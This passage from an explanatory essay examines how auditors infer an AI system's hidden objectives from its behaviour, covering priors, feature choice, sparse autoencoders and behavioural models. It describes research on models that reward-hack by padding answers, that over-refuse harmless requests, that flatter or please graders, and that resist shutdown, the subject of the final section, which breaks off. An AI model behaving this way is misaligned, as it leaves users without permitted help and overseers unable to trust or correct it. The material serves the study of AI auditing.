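The prior has its largest effect when features move together. If courtesy and flattery rise and fall together in every reply an auditor has collected, the auditor might learn from the replies that the two weights add up to 2, but not how the total divides between them. If both weights have the same prior variance, the most probable division is 1 and 1. If the auditor gives flattery a quarter of courtesy's variance, it becomes 1.6 for courtesy and 0.4 for flattery.

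Both answers give the same ranking of all the collected replies, but one auditor would report that the assistant values flattery as much as courtesy, and the other would report that it mostly values courtesy.

The prior probably had little effect on the 75.2% accuracy figure, because any reasonable prior would give similar rankings after enough pairs. But the prior could have strongly affected which features received the weight.

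### Why a narrower posterior may not settle the verdict

Bou and colleagues measure progress by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix. With independent weights, this is the sum of the logarithms of the variances:

log σ₁² + log σ₂² + …

They treat a steady fall in this number as evidence that the audit is resolving the ambiguity between rewards. In a comparison on the smaller Llama model, the number was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five.

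The log-determinant, which measures total uncertainty, can fall a long way without the main question being answered. Suppose the weights on courtesy and flattery each have a prior variance of 1, so the log-determinant starts at 0. After many replies, the variance falls to 0.01 in the direction where both weights rise together. It stays at 1 in the direction where one rises and the other falls, because the replies contain no information about the difference between the weights. The log-determinant is now −4.6. Ten times as many replies would lower it to −6.9, but the auditor would still have learned nothing about whether the assistant prefers courtesy to flattery.

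The mean-field approximation makes this worse. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-feature case of this kind for linear regression, where the exact posterior can be calculated. In the paper's formula, each approximate variance is 1 divided by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. For courtesy and flattery, this gives each weight a variance of 0.02 instead of the true 0.5.

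If an audit using the equal-variance prior estimates both weights at 1, the exact posterior gives a 76% probability that the weight on flattery is above 0.5, while the approximation gives more than 99.9%. An auditor who used the approximation would think the evidence had almost settled the question, but most of that apparent certainty would come from the approximation.

The log-determinant also looks better than it should, at −7.8 instead of −4.6. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that when the true posterior is Gaussian, this approximation never makes the log-determinant too high, and makes it too low whenever the weights are correlated. The proof doesn't strictly apply to the language-model audit, because the Bradley–Terry posterior isn't exactly Gaussian. In the paper's non-Gaussian examples, the approximate variances were too small on average, though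 not for every weight.

Odgers and colleagues prove that, for inputs resembling the training data, the approximation overstates the uncertainty of predictions on average. In an extreme case, it leaves that uncertainty as high as it was under the prior. For the assistant, it would overstate the uncertainty about replies that are both courteous and flattering, and greatly understate it for a reply that flatters rudely. But an auditor would want to look at rude flattery to separate the two objectives.

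The log-determinant also depends on the number of features. Bou and colleagues report −897 for the smaller Llama model and −1,285 for the larger one, and interpret the lower value as a sign that rewards are easier to identify in larger models. But the larger model represents text with 4,096 numbers, twice as many as the smaller one. If every number is a feature, the typical variance per weight (the geometric mean) is 0.65 for the smaller model and 0.73 for the larger one, so by that measure the larger model's posterior is wider.

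If the prior variance was 1, a typical variance of 0.65 means the pairs reduced the standard deviation of a typical weight by only about a fifth. Most of the spread would still come from the prior. A different σ₀ would change both this conclusion and the starting value of the log-determinant. Doubling the prior variance would raise that starting value by 2,048 × log 2, or about 1,420, which is roughly twice the gap between −196 and −897.

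A more useful number would be the ratio of posterior to prior variance in the direction that the verdict depends on. In the example that ratio is 1, so the auditor could see that the replies had contributed nothing. The calculation would need an approximation that allows weights to be correlated.

### One batch or five

The comparison between one round and five needs particular care. Exact Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the probability of every pair, and the order and grouping of a multiplication don't affect the answer. An auditor who processes all the pairs at once should therefore end up with the same posterior as one who processes them in five rounds. Bou and colleagues found a large difference in the log-determinant and much smaller differences in performance:

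| Smaller Llama model, toxicity | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| AUC for classifying single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Uncertainty from not knowing the reward (single texts) | 0.127 | 0.068 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |

They credit the sequential procedure with making the reward much easier to identify. But if both versions used the same pairs, the difference would have to come from errors in the approximation or in the fitting. In the linear case that Odgers and colleagues study, grouping the pairs into rounds wouldn't change the mean-field variances, because each round adds to the precision (1 divided by the variance) of each weight. The Bradley–Terry model isn't linear, so grouping could make some difference there. The fitting could also matter, because the sequential version ran 3,000 optimisation steps in each of its five rounds.

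A simpler explanation is that the single-round version used only a fifth of the pairs. Bou and colleagues don't state how many it used, but elsewhere they contrast sequential updating with "single-round inference" and point to results from the round-one posterior, which did use a fifth.

A rough calculation is consistent with this. With 2,048 features and a prior variance of 1, a log-determinant of −196 means the precision of a typical weight rose from 1 to about 1.10. Five times as much evidence would raise it to about 1.50, giving a log-determinant of about −830, fairly close to the reported −897.

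The accuracy figures, however, suggest that the single-round version in the table is not the round-one posterior. The paper reports that pairwise accuracy rose over the five rounds, so the round-one posterior should be less accurate than the finished sequential version, but the single-round version is slightly more accurate.

The fall from −196 to −897 is evidence that updating in rounds is better than updating all at once only if both versions used the same pairs. Otherwise, it may result from more data, which would narrow the posterior under almost any method.

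### What the authors list as limitations

Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward on fixed features is restrictive for complex behaviour, and that weak features can hide the structure of a task. They note that their ground truth came from an automated classifier and that they tested only small and medium-sized models. They suggest richer, non-linear rewards as a next step.

They also suggest replacing the prior with a structured one, such as a sparsity prior, which favours rewards that depend on only a few features. This could make the inferred reward easier to read, but it would add another assumption about the model. In the courtesy and flattery example, a strong sparsity prior would favour putting the entire weight of 2 on one feature, but the auditor still wouldn't know which one.

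## How does the choice of features decide what an audit can find?

In the courtesy and flattery example, the auditor measured both properties. If the auditor had measured only courtesy, they could not have assigned any weight to flattery, regardless of the prior or the number of replies.

An objective that the feature space can't express has a prior probability of zero, like one left off the list of candidates. No evidence can raise that probability, because zero multiplied by any Bayes factor is still zero. A low prior is much easier to overcome. An auditor who gives approval-seeking one chance in a million needs only eight replies, each with a Bayes factor of 6 in its favor, to consider it more likely than not.

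Auditors can exclude objectives through their choice of features without noticing. If the reward is a weighted sum of courtesy and the customer's wealth, courtesy adds the same amount whoever the customer is, so the sum can't express an objective of being courteous only to the rich. The reward in Bou and colleagues' audit depends only on the continuation, which rules out an objective like agreeing with whatever the user believes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines a separate problem for incomplete feature sets, in which the observer has to find the features as well as the reward.

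### A missing feature

Suppose an assistant values flattery at 2 points per unit and doesn't value courtesy at all. The auditor measures only courtesy, and in the collected replies each unit of courtesy comes with 0.8 units of flattery. The auditor will infer a weight of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 on courtesy. This inferred reward predicts the collected choices exactly as well as the true one, and collecting more replies of the same kind only makes the estimate of 1.6 more precise. The inferred reward fails when replies are courteous but not flattering. For example, the auditor would wrongly expect the assistant to favour polite criticism.

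Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, observed this mistake in an experiment where twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's software modelled their movements using only three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. The researchers asked participants to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of these features measured. Some of the routes also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of them the software inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

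### A coarse feature

An auditor who records only whether a reply contains praise can't tell an assistant that encourages good work from one that flatters bad work. An assistant with an α of 1 that values praise at 2 points for good work and 0 for bad work will praise good work 88% of the time and bad work 50% of the time. If half the work in the test is good, the auditor will see praise in 69% of replies and infer a weight of 0.8 on praise.

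An assistant that valued only undeserved praise would produce the same 69% and the same weight, but in this case the transcripts contain enough information to tell the two assistants apart. An auditor who also recorded the quality of the work would find that the first assistant praises 88% of good work and 50% of bad work, and that the second does the reverse.

### A change of units

Even when the auditor measures everything relevant, the scale of each measurement can affect the result. Suppose courtesy and flattery always rise and fall together, and the auditor's scales give c points of flattery for every point of courtesy. A reply with courtesy x then has flattery cx, and its reward is:

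w₁x + w₂cx = (w₁ + c × w₂)x

Behaviour reveals only the total in brackets, T. A Gaussian prior with equal variances favours the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are:

w₁ = T / (1 + c²) and w₂ = cT / (1 + c²)

Flattery contributes c × w₂ to the total, so its share of the inferred reward is c² / (1 + c²). A Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak, instead favours the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values. When c is 2, flattery can account for the whole reward with a weight of T/2, while courtesy would need a weight of T, so the most probable solution gives courtesy a weight of zero.

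| Points of flattery per point of courtesy (c) | Flattery's share, Gaussian prior | Flattery's share, Laplace prior (most probable solution) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | 99% | 100% |

The assistant behaves identically in every row, but switching from a five-point to a ten-point scale for flattery could change an auditor's conclusion from courtesy and flattery mattering equally to flattery mattering four times as much. Doubling the scale has the same effect as quadrupling the prior variance of flattery's weight.

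If the auditor rescales the features to the same spread, as Bou and colleagues do, c becomes 1 and the Gaussian share becomes 50%. But that share then depends on how many features the auditor has for each property. With three interchangeable measures of flattery and one of courtesy, flattery's share would be 75%.

### Where the features come from

The most readable features are properties that people have named. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes human preferences along five dimensions: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Each dimension has five sub-features, such as clarity and vividness for style. A language model predicts which sub-feature in each dimension led people to prefer one reply to another. It must choose exactly one per dimension, so a preference based on something else would still be assigned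 to five of the 25 sub-features. An auditor could ask a panel of experts for a better list, but that list might also be incomplete.

Embeddings, such as the thousands of internal numbers that Bou and colleagues used, can express far more, but each number rarely has a clear meaning on its own. A wide feature space can also make the reward harder to identify. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) point out that a highly flexible reward model can fit limited data in many ways. They instead used probes, simple classifiers that each detect one concept from a model's internal activations. Training the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT on rewards from these probes made it 58% less likely to state falsehoods when other probes also ran to catch its mistakes. But each probe detects only a concept that someone chose to label.

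Sparse autoencoders are meant to find readable features without researchers having to name them in advance. An autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's activations by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers then label each pattern by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Beigi and colleagues built their IR³ audit on this method. They trained a reward network to pick out the aligned model's reply from a set that also contained four replies by the original model. The network's last step is a weighted sum of its internal numbers, so when the autoencoder splits those numbers into features, the reward splits in the same way:

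reward ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + a constant

Here f is how active a feature is in a reply, and ω is the fixed number of points per unit of that activity. For all but the most active features, f is set to zero.

Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstructed reward against five known reward models. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. In pairwise comparisons, the reconstructed and known rewards agreed 84% to 88% of the time.

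They then looked for features that encourage reward hacking. In a set of hacked replies, they flagged any feature that added to the reward and whose average contribution was more than two standard deviations above normal. They found 22 such features for a model that wrote overlong answers, and grouped them into elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding. For an overcautious model, they found 19, covering refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

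The flagged features distinguished hacked replies from normal ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the original reward or simple rules such as length. The abstract also gives a precision above 90%, but none of the results tables report precision at that level. When the researchers retrained the overcautious model with a penalty on the flagged features, its refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%.

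Beigi and colleagues gave IR³ examples of each kind of hacking, though they write that it found these patterns "without being told what to look for". They acknowledge that its need for perhaps 100 to 500 such examples limits its use against hacking that nobody anticipated. An auditor who didn't suspect overcaution would have no examples of it to supply.

### How stable autoencoder features are

The features that an autoencoder finds depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. In nine runs on a smaller model, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US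 Supreme Court citations.

TopK autoencoders, the type IR³ uses, varied more between runs than an older type. A single run might therefore contain no feature for flattery, and the points that flattery earned would go to whichever features overlapped with it. Beigi and colleagues don't report whether a second run would flag the same 22 features.

Better autoencoder designs make features somewhat more consistent between runs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) compared the features that activated for the same text in two runs. On the small model Pythia-160M, the overlap (where 1 means identical sets) was 0.40 with a standard TopK autoencoder and 0.63 when features could also take negative values. They also proved that two encoders can share a dictionary and rebuild the activations equally well, yet activate different features for the same input.

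Autoencoders can also produce coarse features. In tests on artificial data, *Position* (2025) found that autoencoders merged several true features into one or ignored some when they could use fewer features at once than the data contained. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that in an optimal autoencoder no feature is active only when another one is. If flattery occurred only in courteous replies, such an autoencoder couldn't have one feature for courtesy and another for flattery. Dorrell also found that real autoencoders satisfy such conditions on their training data but increasingly violate them on more distant data, which is a concern for auditors who test unusual situations.

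Feature labels can also be coarse. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) lists a feature for "guidance and support" with a weight of +0.00036. The feature activates on an offer of further help, but also on a remark about narrative techniques in stories of oppression. Its weight is hard to interpret without knowing how active the feature usually is.

### What else the AI could have done

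To infer a preference from a choice, an observer needs to know the alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

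The same error can reverse an auditor's conclusion about an AI. Suppose an assistant prefers short replies but, because of a quirk in its training, can write only 300 or 400 words, so it writes 300. An auditor who believes the options were 100, 200 and 300 words sees the assistant choose the longest and infers that it likes length. If the auditor had assumed that every length from 100 to 500 words was possible, the choice would have fallen in the middle and suggested no strong preference.

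Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four small grid worlds containing lava. They measured how much worse a robot performed, by the person's true reward, than it would have with the right list of options. The median loss was zero for every type of error, but the average loss was 0.23 when the robot's list included all the person's real options plus a better one that the person didn't have. When the list also left out some of the real options, as in the 300-word example, the average rose to 2.06 because a few cases had very large losses. The researchers suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

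An observer can tell that their list of a person's options is wrong if the person chooses something that isn't on it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses the harder case, where everything observed is possible under the observer's assumptions, so no single observation exposes the error. For instance, a language model may give a vague answer because it doesn't know a precise one, but an auditor who assumes that it does know may conclude that it is hiding something. Further vague answers would seem to confirm this, so the auditor would need separate evidence of what the model knows.

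### Which checks reveal a missing feature

If a measured feature is closely correlated with the missing one, several common checks will fail to detect the omission. A narrower posterior shows only that the auditor is more certain about the weights on the listed features. Trying other priors over those weights doesn't help, because all of them give the missing objective a probability of zero. Accurate predictions on new replies may show only that the two features are still correlated. Retraining a model on the inferred reward can also give a false pass, since a model rewarded for courtesy may learn flattery too.

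A missing feature is easier to detect when no feature on the list correlates with it. Bobu and colleagues infer α along with the weights instead of fixing it in advance. If no set of weights explains the behaviour, the best-fitting α is low for all of them, so the behaviour looks almost random. Confidence was high in 10 of the 12 demonstrations in which participants avoided the laptop, which was on the robot's list, but low for every hypothesis when they protected their bodies by routes unrelated to the laptop.

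In a later experiment, 12 people corrected a moving robot arm by pushing it. The robot learned better from corrections about an unlisted feature when it estimated α than when it used a fixed value. The two methods did not differ significantly for listed features.

A low α can also be a false alarm. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually instead of straight down, so their demonstrations looked noisy even though the feature was on the list. The opposite error is more likely with a large feature space, because it can explain almost any single piece of behaviour. The 75% accuracy in Bou and colleagues' audit is also ambiguous, because the errors might come from randomness or from something their features couldn't express.

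Comparing feature sets can help separate these explanations. If a list of named properties ranks 65% of new pairs correctly and embeddings rank 75%, the list must be missing something that matters. An auditor could then read the pairs that only the embeddings ranked correctly and look for what they have in common. Equal scores would be less informative, since both sets might lack the same feature.

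Once someone suspects which feature is missing, they can add it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that asks for demonstrations when its features can't explain a correction. To teach it about the laptop, a person moves the arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance, several times in different directions, and the robot learns a new feature from these movements. An auditor could do something similar with a series of replies that runs from fawning to blunt. But the researchers could reasonably assume that the person knew what they were trying to correct, whereas an auditor may have nobody who knows which feature is missing.

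Other methods help only with features already on the list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) treats a feature as poorly taught if its value varies widely between demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses that diagnosis to build a prior that is narrow for well-taught features, flat for poorly taught ones and close to zero for those that a language model labels irrelevant. The robot then asks people to choose between options that differ on the uncertain features. In simulations with few questions, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8%.

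For the courteous assistant, the equivalent would be to make it choose between polite criticism and rude flattery. But if the language model had wrongly marked flattery as irrelevant, the prior would weaken the effect of any evidence for it.

An auditor can also test the feature space by training a copy of the model to pursue a known objective and then auditing the copy. Marks and colleagues did this with the objective of pleasing graders. If the auditor concludes that a model trained only to flatter values courtesy, the features probably can't separate flattery from courtesy. This test works only for objectives that someone has thought to plant.

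## How much turns on the assumed link between objectives and behaviour?

An auditor who has measured the right features still has to make an assumption about how the system acts on its reward. That assumption can change the size of an inferred preference, and sometimes its direction.

### The three standard models

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examine the three behavioural models that researchers use most.

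Under **optimality**, the system always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a), which is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

**Boltzmann rationality** makes better actions more likely without ruling out worse ones:

probability of action a in situation s ∝ e^(α × Q(s, a))

With two options, this is the noisy-choice formula from the example of the polite assistant.

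Under **maximum causal entropy**, the system also gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Its policy maximises the expected sum, over all steps t, of:

γ^t × (reward at step t + λ × entropy of the choice at step t)

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, and λ sets the size of the bonus.

For a single choice, the maximum-entropy model gives the same probabilities as a Boltzmann model with α = 1/λ, but over several steps the two can differ. Suppose an assistant can pick task A, which it can finish in one way, or task B, which it can finish in ten ways. Each way earns 5 points, with no discounting. A Boltzmann-rational assistant picks each task half the time. A maximum-entropy assistant with a λ of 1 is equally likely to take any of the eleven ways, so it picks task B 91% of the time. An auditor who saw that 91% and assumed Boltzmann rationality with an α of 1 would infer a 2.3-point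 preference for task B, although both tasks earn 5 points.

### A harmful choice in 5% of trials

Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between a safe option and a harmful one, and takes the harmful one in 5% of trials. The odds are 19 to 1, so under Boltzmann rationality:

reward gap in favour of the safe option = ln 19 / α ≈ 2.94 / α

Suppose instead that the system misreads the options in 10% of trials and picks at random in those. It will take the harmful option in half of them, or 5% of all trials, even if it would never choose harm knowingly. Alternatively, the system might attempt harm in every trial but succeed in only 5%.

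| Assumed link | What the 5% implies |
|---|---|
| Optimal choice | The two options are worth exactly the same |
| Boltzmann, α = 1 | The safe option is worth 2.94 points more |
| Boltzmann, α = 3 | The safe option is worth 0.98 points more |
| Random slips in 10% of trials | The safe option is worth more, by an unknown amount |
| Harm attempted every time, 5% success | The harmful option is worth more, by an unknown amount |

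More trials of the same kind would not help the auditor choose between the rows of the table, but changing the incentives might. If the auditor makes the harmful option worth 2 points more, the Boltzmann model with an α of 1 predicts that harmful choices will rise to 28%. A system that strongly prefers the safe option and chooses the harmful one only when it slips will stay at 5%. However, it is difficult to find an incentive that the system values at 2 points.

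The auditor should also vary the order of the options. The 5% could be an average of 10% when the harmful option comes first and 0% when it comes second. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that all but one of the open-weight models tested leaned towards the first option on a list, although the models' choices largely satisfied the standard axioms of utility theory.

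### Measuring the error in an inferred reward

Skalse and Abate ask how far an inferred reward can be from the true one when the auditor assumes one behavioural model and the system follows another. They call the assumed model ε-robust to that mistake if it meets four conditions:

- If the assumed model with one reward and the real model with another produce the same behaviour, the two rewards are at most ε apart.
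- If two rewards produce the same behaviour under the assumed model, they are also at most ε apart. The auditor would therefore get a good answer if the assumption were correct.
- The assumed model can produce every behaviour that the real one can.
- The two models are different.

The distance between rewards is a STARC metric. To calculate it, Skalse and Abate first remove differences that cannot affect how a reward ranks policies. These include potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible results of an action that leave its average unchanged. They then rescale each reward to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between the two:

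STARC distance = ½ × ‖standardised reward 1 − standardised reward 2‖

A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between three replies worth 2, 1 and 0 points. Changing the points to 20, 10 and 0 gives a reward at distance 0 from the original, swapping the points of the top two replies gives a distance of 0.5, and reversing all three gives 1. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards. By their formula, unrelated (orthogonal) rewards are about 0.71 apart, but an error of 0.5 is still large.

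They then work out exactly which mistakes the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models tolerate. The system's real behaviour must be what the assumed model would produce from a reward within ε of the true one. An auditor can therefore tolerate a bias that works like a small change of objective, such as a slight extra preference for long replies. The optimality model can't meet the definition when ε is small, because two rewards can have the same best policy and still rank the other policies differently.

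### Why a mild mistake can cause a large error

The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are continuous, meaning a small change in reward produces a small change in behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model can guarantee an error below 1 if the observed behaviour is even slightly inaccurate.

Opposite objectives can produce almost identical behaviour. With an α of 1, a system that values harm at 0.01 points less than safety takes the harmful option 49.75% of the time, and one that values harm at 0.01 points more takes it 50.25% of the time. An auditor would need about 160,000 trials before either rate was two standard errors from 50%. Considering only large rewards doesn't solve the problem, since rewards of 100 and 100.01 still differ by only 0.01.

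The 5% example is much less fragile. If the true rate were 4% or 6%, the inferred gap at an α of 1 would be 3.18 or 2.75 points instead of 2.94, and the safe option would still score higher.

Errors in the discount rate work differently. Unless actions have no effect on what happens next, any mismatch between the assumed rate and the real one prevents all three standard models from guaranteeing a distance below 0.5. The mismatch can be tiny, as the coding assistant shows with its choice between 6 points for a hasty program and 10 points, one step later, for a tested one. Suppose its real discount rate is 0.89 and the auditor assumes 0.90. Now add 356 points for writing the tests and deduct 400 for handing in the program afterwards. At 0.89 the two changes cancel exactly, so the assistant behaves as before. At 0.90 the careful route is worth:

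356 + 0.90 × (10 − 400) = 5

That is less than the 6 points for the hasty program. Both rewards fit the assistant's real behaviour, but at the auditor's discount rate the careful route scores highest under one and lowest under the other.

A similar result holds if the auditor is wrong about the effects of actions, since two rewards can favour the same behaviour at one email reply rate and different behaviour at another. In Skalse and Abate's example, two rewards both favour going right on a slippery floor, but one of them favours going left on a firm floor.

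A wrong α, by contrast, only rescales the inferred reward, so it never changes how that reward ranks policies. The error matters only if the auditor's conclusion depends on how strong a preference is.

### A more favourable result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that a tiny error in the behavioural model can ruin the inference. But their construction changes behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely to happen in practice. Under two further conditions, they prove a limit on the error:

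expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the auditor improves the behavioural model enough to halve this divergence, the limit on the error also halves.

One condition is that a single reward fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount c as the reward weights change. Hong and colleagues illustrate the idea with the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make that person switch to vanilla.

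For a Boltzmann choice between two options, c is at most α² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful option. If α is 1, the multiplier 2/c is at least 42 when p is 5% and at least 2,000 when p is 0.1%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare behaviour, which is often what a safety auditor cares about most.

A system that sometimes slips breaks the second condition altogether. Once its preference for the safe option is strong enough, almost all its harmful choices are slips. Strengthening the preference further barely changes the probability of a harmful choice, so the curve flattens instead of continuing to bend downwards.

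Skalse and Abate object that the first condition fails in most real cases, because many rewards usually fit equally well. They call the second condition opaque and say that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it normally holds. They also criticise measuring error by the straight-line distance between reward weights. Doubling every weight moves a reward a long way by this measure without changing how it ranks policies. Two tiny rewards of opposite sign are close together, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

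The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a version for errors in the discount rate. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 point, and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.89, their version allows a divergence of 7.3. For comparison, no policy can diverge from random choice among four actions by more than 1.39.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. They simulated players who were short-sighted, misunderstood their surroundings or were still learning, in grid worlds and in the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model came closer to the players' real behaviour, the inferred reward became more accurate. But each experiment inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and an audit that has to judge how much of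 an AI's behaviour is due to courtesy and how much to flattery can go wrong in more ways.

### Do worst-case theorems predict typical errors?

Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a single pair of rewards can make a model fail, however strange those rewards are. The discount-rate example needed a bonus of 356 points and a deduction of 400 to reverse a choice between 6 points and 10. If the auditor can rule out changes of more than 20 points, the same error in the discount rate moves the comparison by at most 0.2 points, which is too little to reverse the choice.

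Skalse and Abate discuss this kind of restriction. Suppose the true reward has a 95% chance of belonging to some set, the auditor searches only that set, and the behavioural model is ε-robust within it. Then the error is at most ε with probability at least 95%. But the auditor needs a prior to choose the set, so two auditors with different priors may disagree about how much error a wrong discount rate can cause.

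In a later review, Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models sometimes caused large errors, which shrank as the models improved. This agrees with what Hong and colleagues observed. The theorems therefore don't reliably indicate the size of a typical error, but they show that a roughly correct behavioural model alone can't give an auditor a guarantee. The experiments also provide little reassurance about qualitative mistakes, such as treating slips as preferences, because these may not be small.

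### Do language models act as if they had a reward?

To fit any of these models, an auditor has to separate what a system wants from what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure for this:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

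In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers separately tested how well it could estimate heights, then simulated the tower it would build if it used that skill fully. If random choice gives 15 cm, full use of the skill gives 17 cm and the model builds 16 cm, its score is 0.5. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. An auditor who fitted a Boltzmann model to the towers alone might conclude that such a language model's objective gave little weight to height. Calculating the score requires knowing the model's goal, which an auditor looking for hidden objectives doesn't know.

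In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. An auditor who assumed the same α throughout could mistake that drop for a weaker desire to reach the goal.

The researchers also decoded a rough map of the grid from the agent's internal activations. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right on that map, which suggests that many of the errors came from false beliefs about the grid. Some of the agreement must be chance, since there are only four possible moves, and the researchers did not show that the decoded map caused the agent's choices.

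The agent also tended to pick up a useless key. When two routes were equally short and one contained the key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If the choice between routes is modelled as a Boltzmann choice with an α of 1, this rate implies that the key was worth about 0.7 points to the agent. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent had instead learned to associate keys with progress in games. They argue that the strong assumptions needed to identify a goal from behaviour are unlikely to hold for such agents.

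Researchers also disagree about whether inconsistent behaviour is evidence against a stable objective. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into a consistent part and a random part, and found that the random share grew as models reasoned longer. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reply that the earlier paper's main measure gives the maximum incoherence score to a model that is right eight times out of nine, but only 0.125 to one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine.

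By that measure, the system that chooses harm in 5% of trials would also be almost entirely incoherent, because its usual choice is the right one. But a Boltzmann-rational system with a stable reward would behave in exactly the same way, so a high score can't show that the harmful choices are just noise.

Graham and colleagues instead asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and counted incompatible answers. Frontier models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Models fine-tuned on narrow bad habits were much less consistent, and one trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. This is a problem for auditors who calibrate a behavioural model on copies of the audited system with planted objectives, because narrow training may make the copies less consistent than the original.

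Even consistent choices may not reveal an objective that guides a model's behaviour in other settings. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared them with fixed alternatives. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often. GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The test is strict, since even one small drop in how often the model chooses an improved version counts as a failure.

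Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly valued outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8%, so the models had room to improve.

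The models did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund a harmful cause, judges chose the models' work over work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. But an auditor who fitted a reward to the models' choices between outcomes, and assumed it also governed their effort, would have predicted a difference in quality that Zhou and Ackerman didn't find.

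## What has happened when people with different assumptions studied the same AI?

In 2025, two research groups studied whether language models resist being shut down, and if so, why. They ran nearly the same experiment on some of the same models but disagreed about what it showed.

### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can keep control of AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, it warned them in a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report more than 100,000 such trials on thirteen models. They counted a model as resisting if it got past the shutdown and answered more problems.

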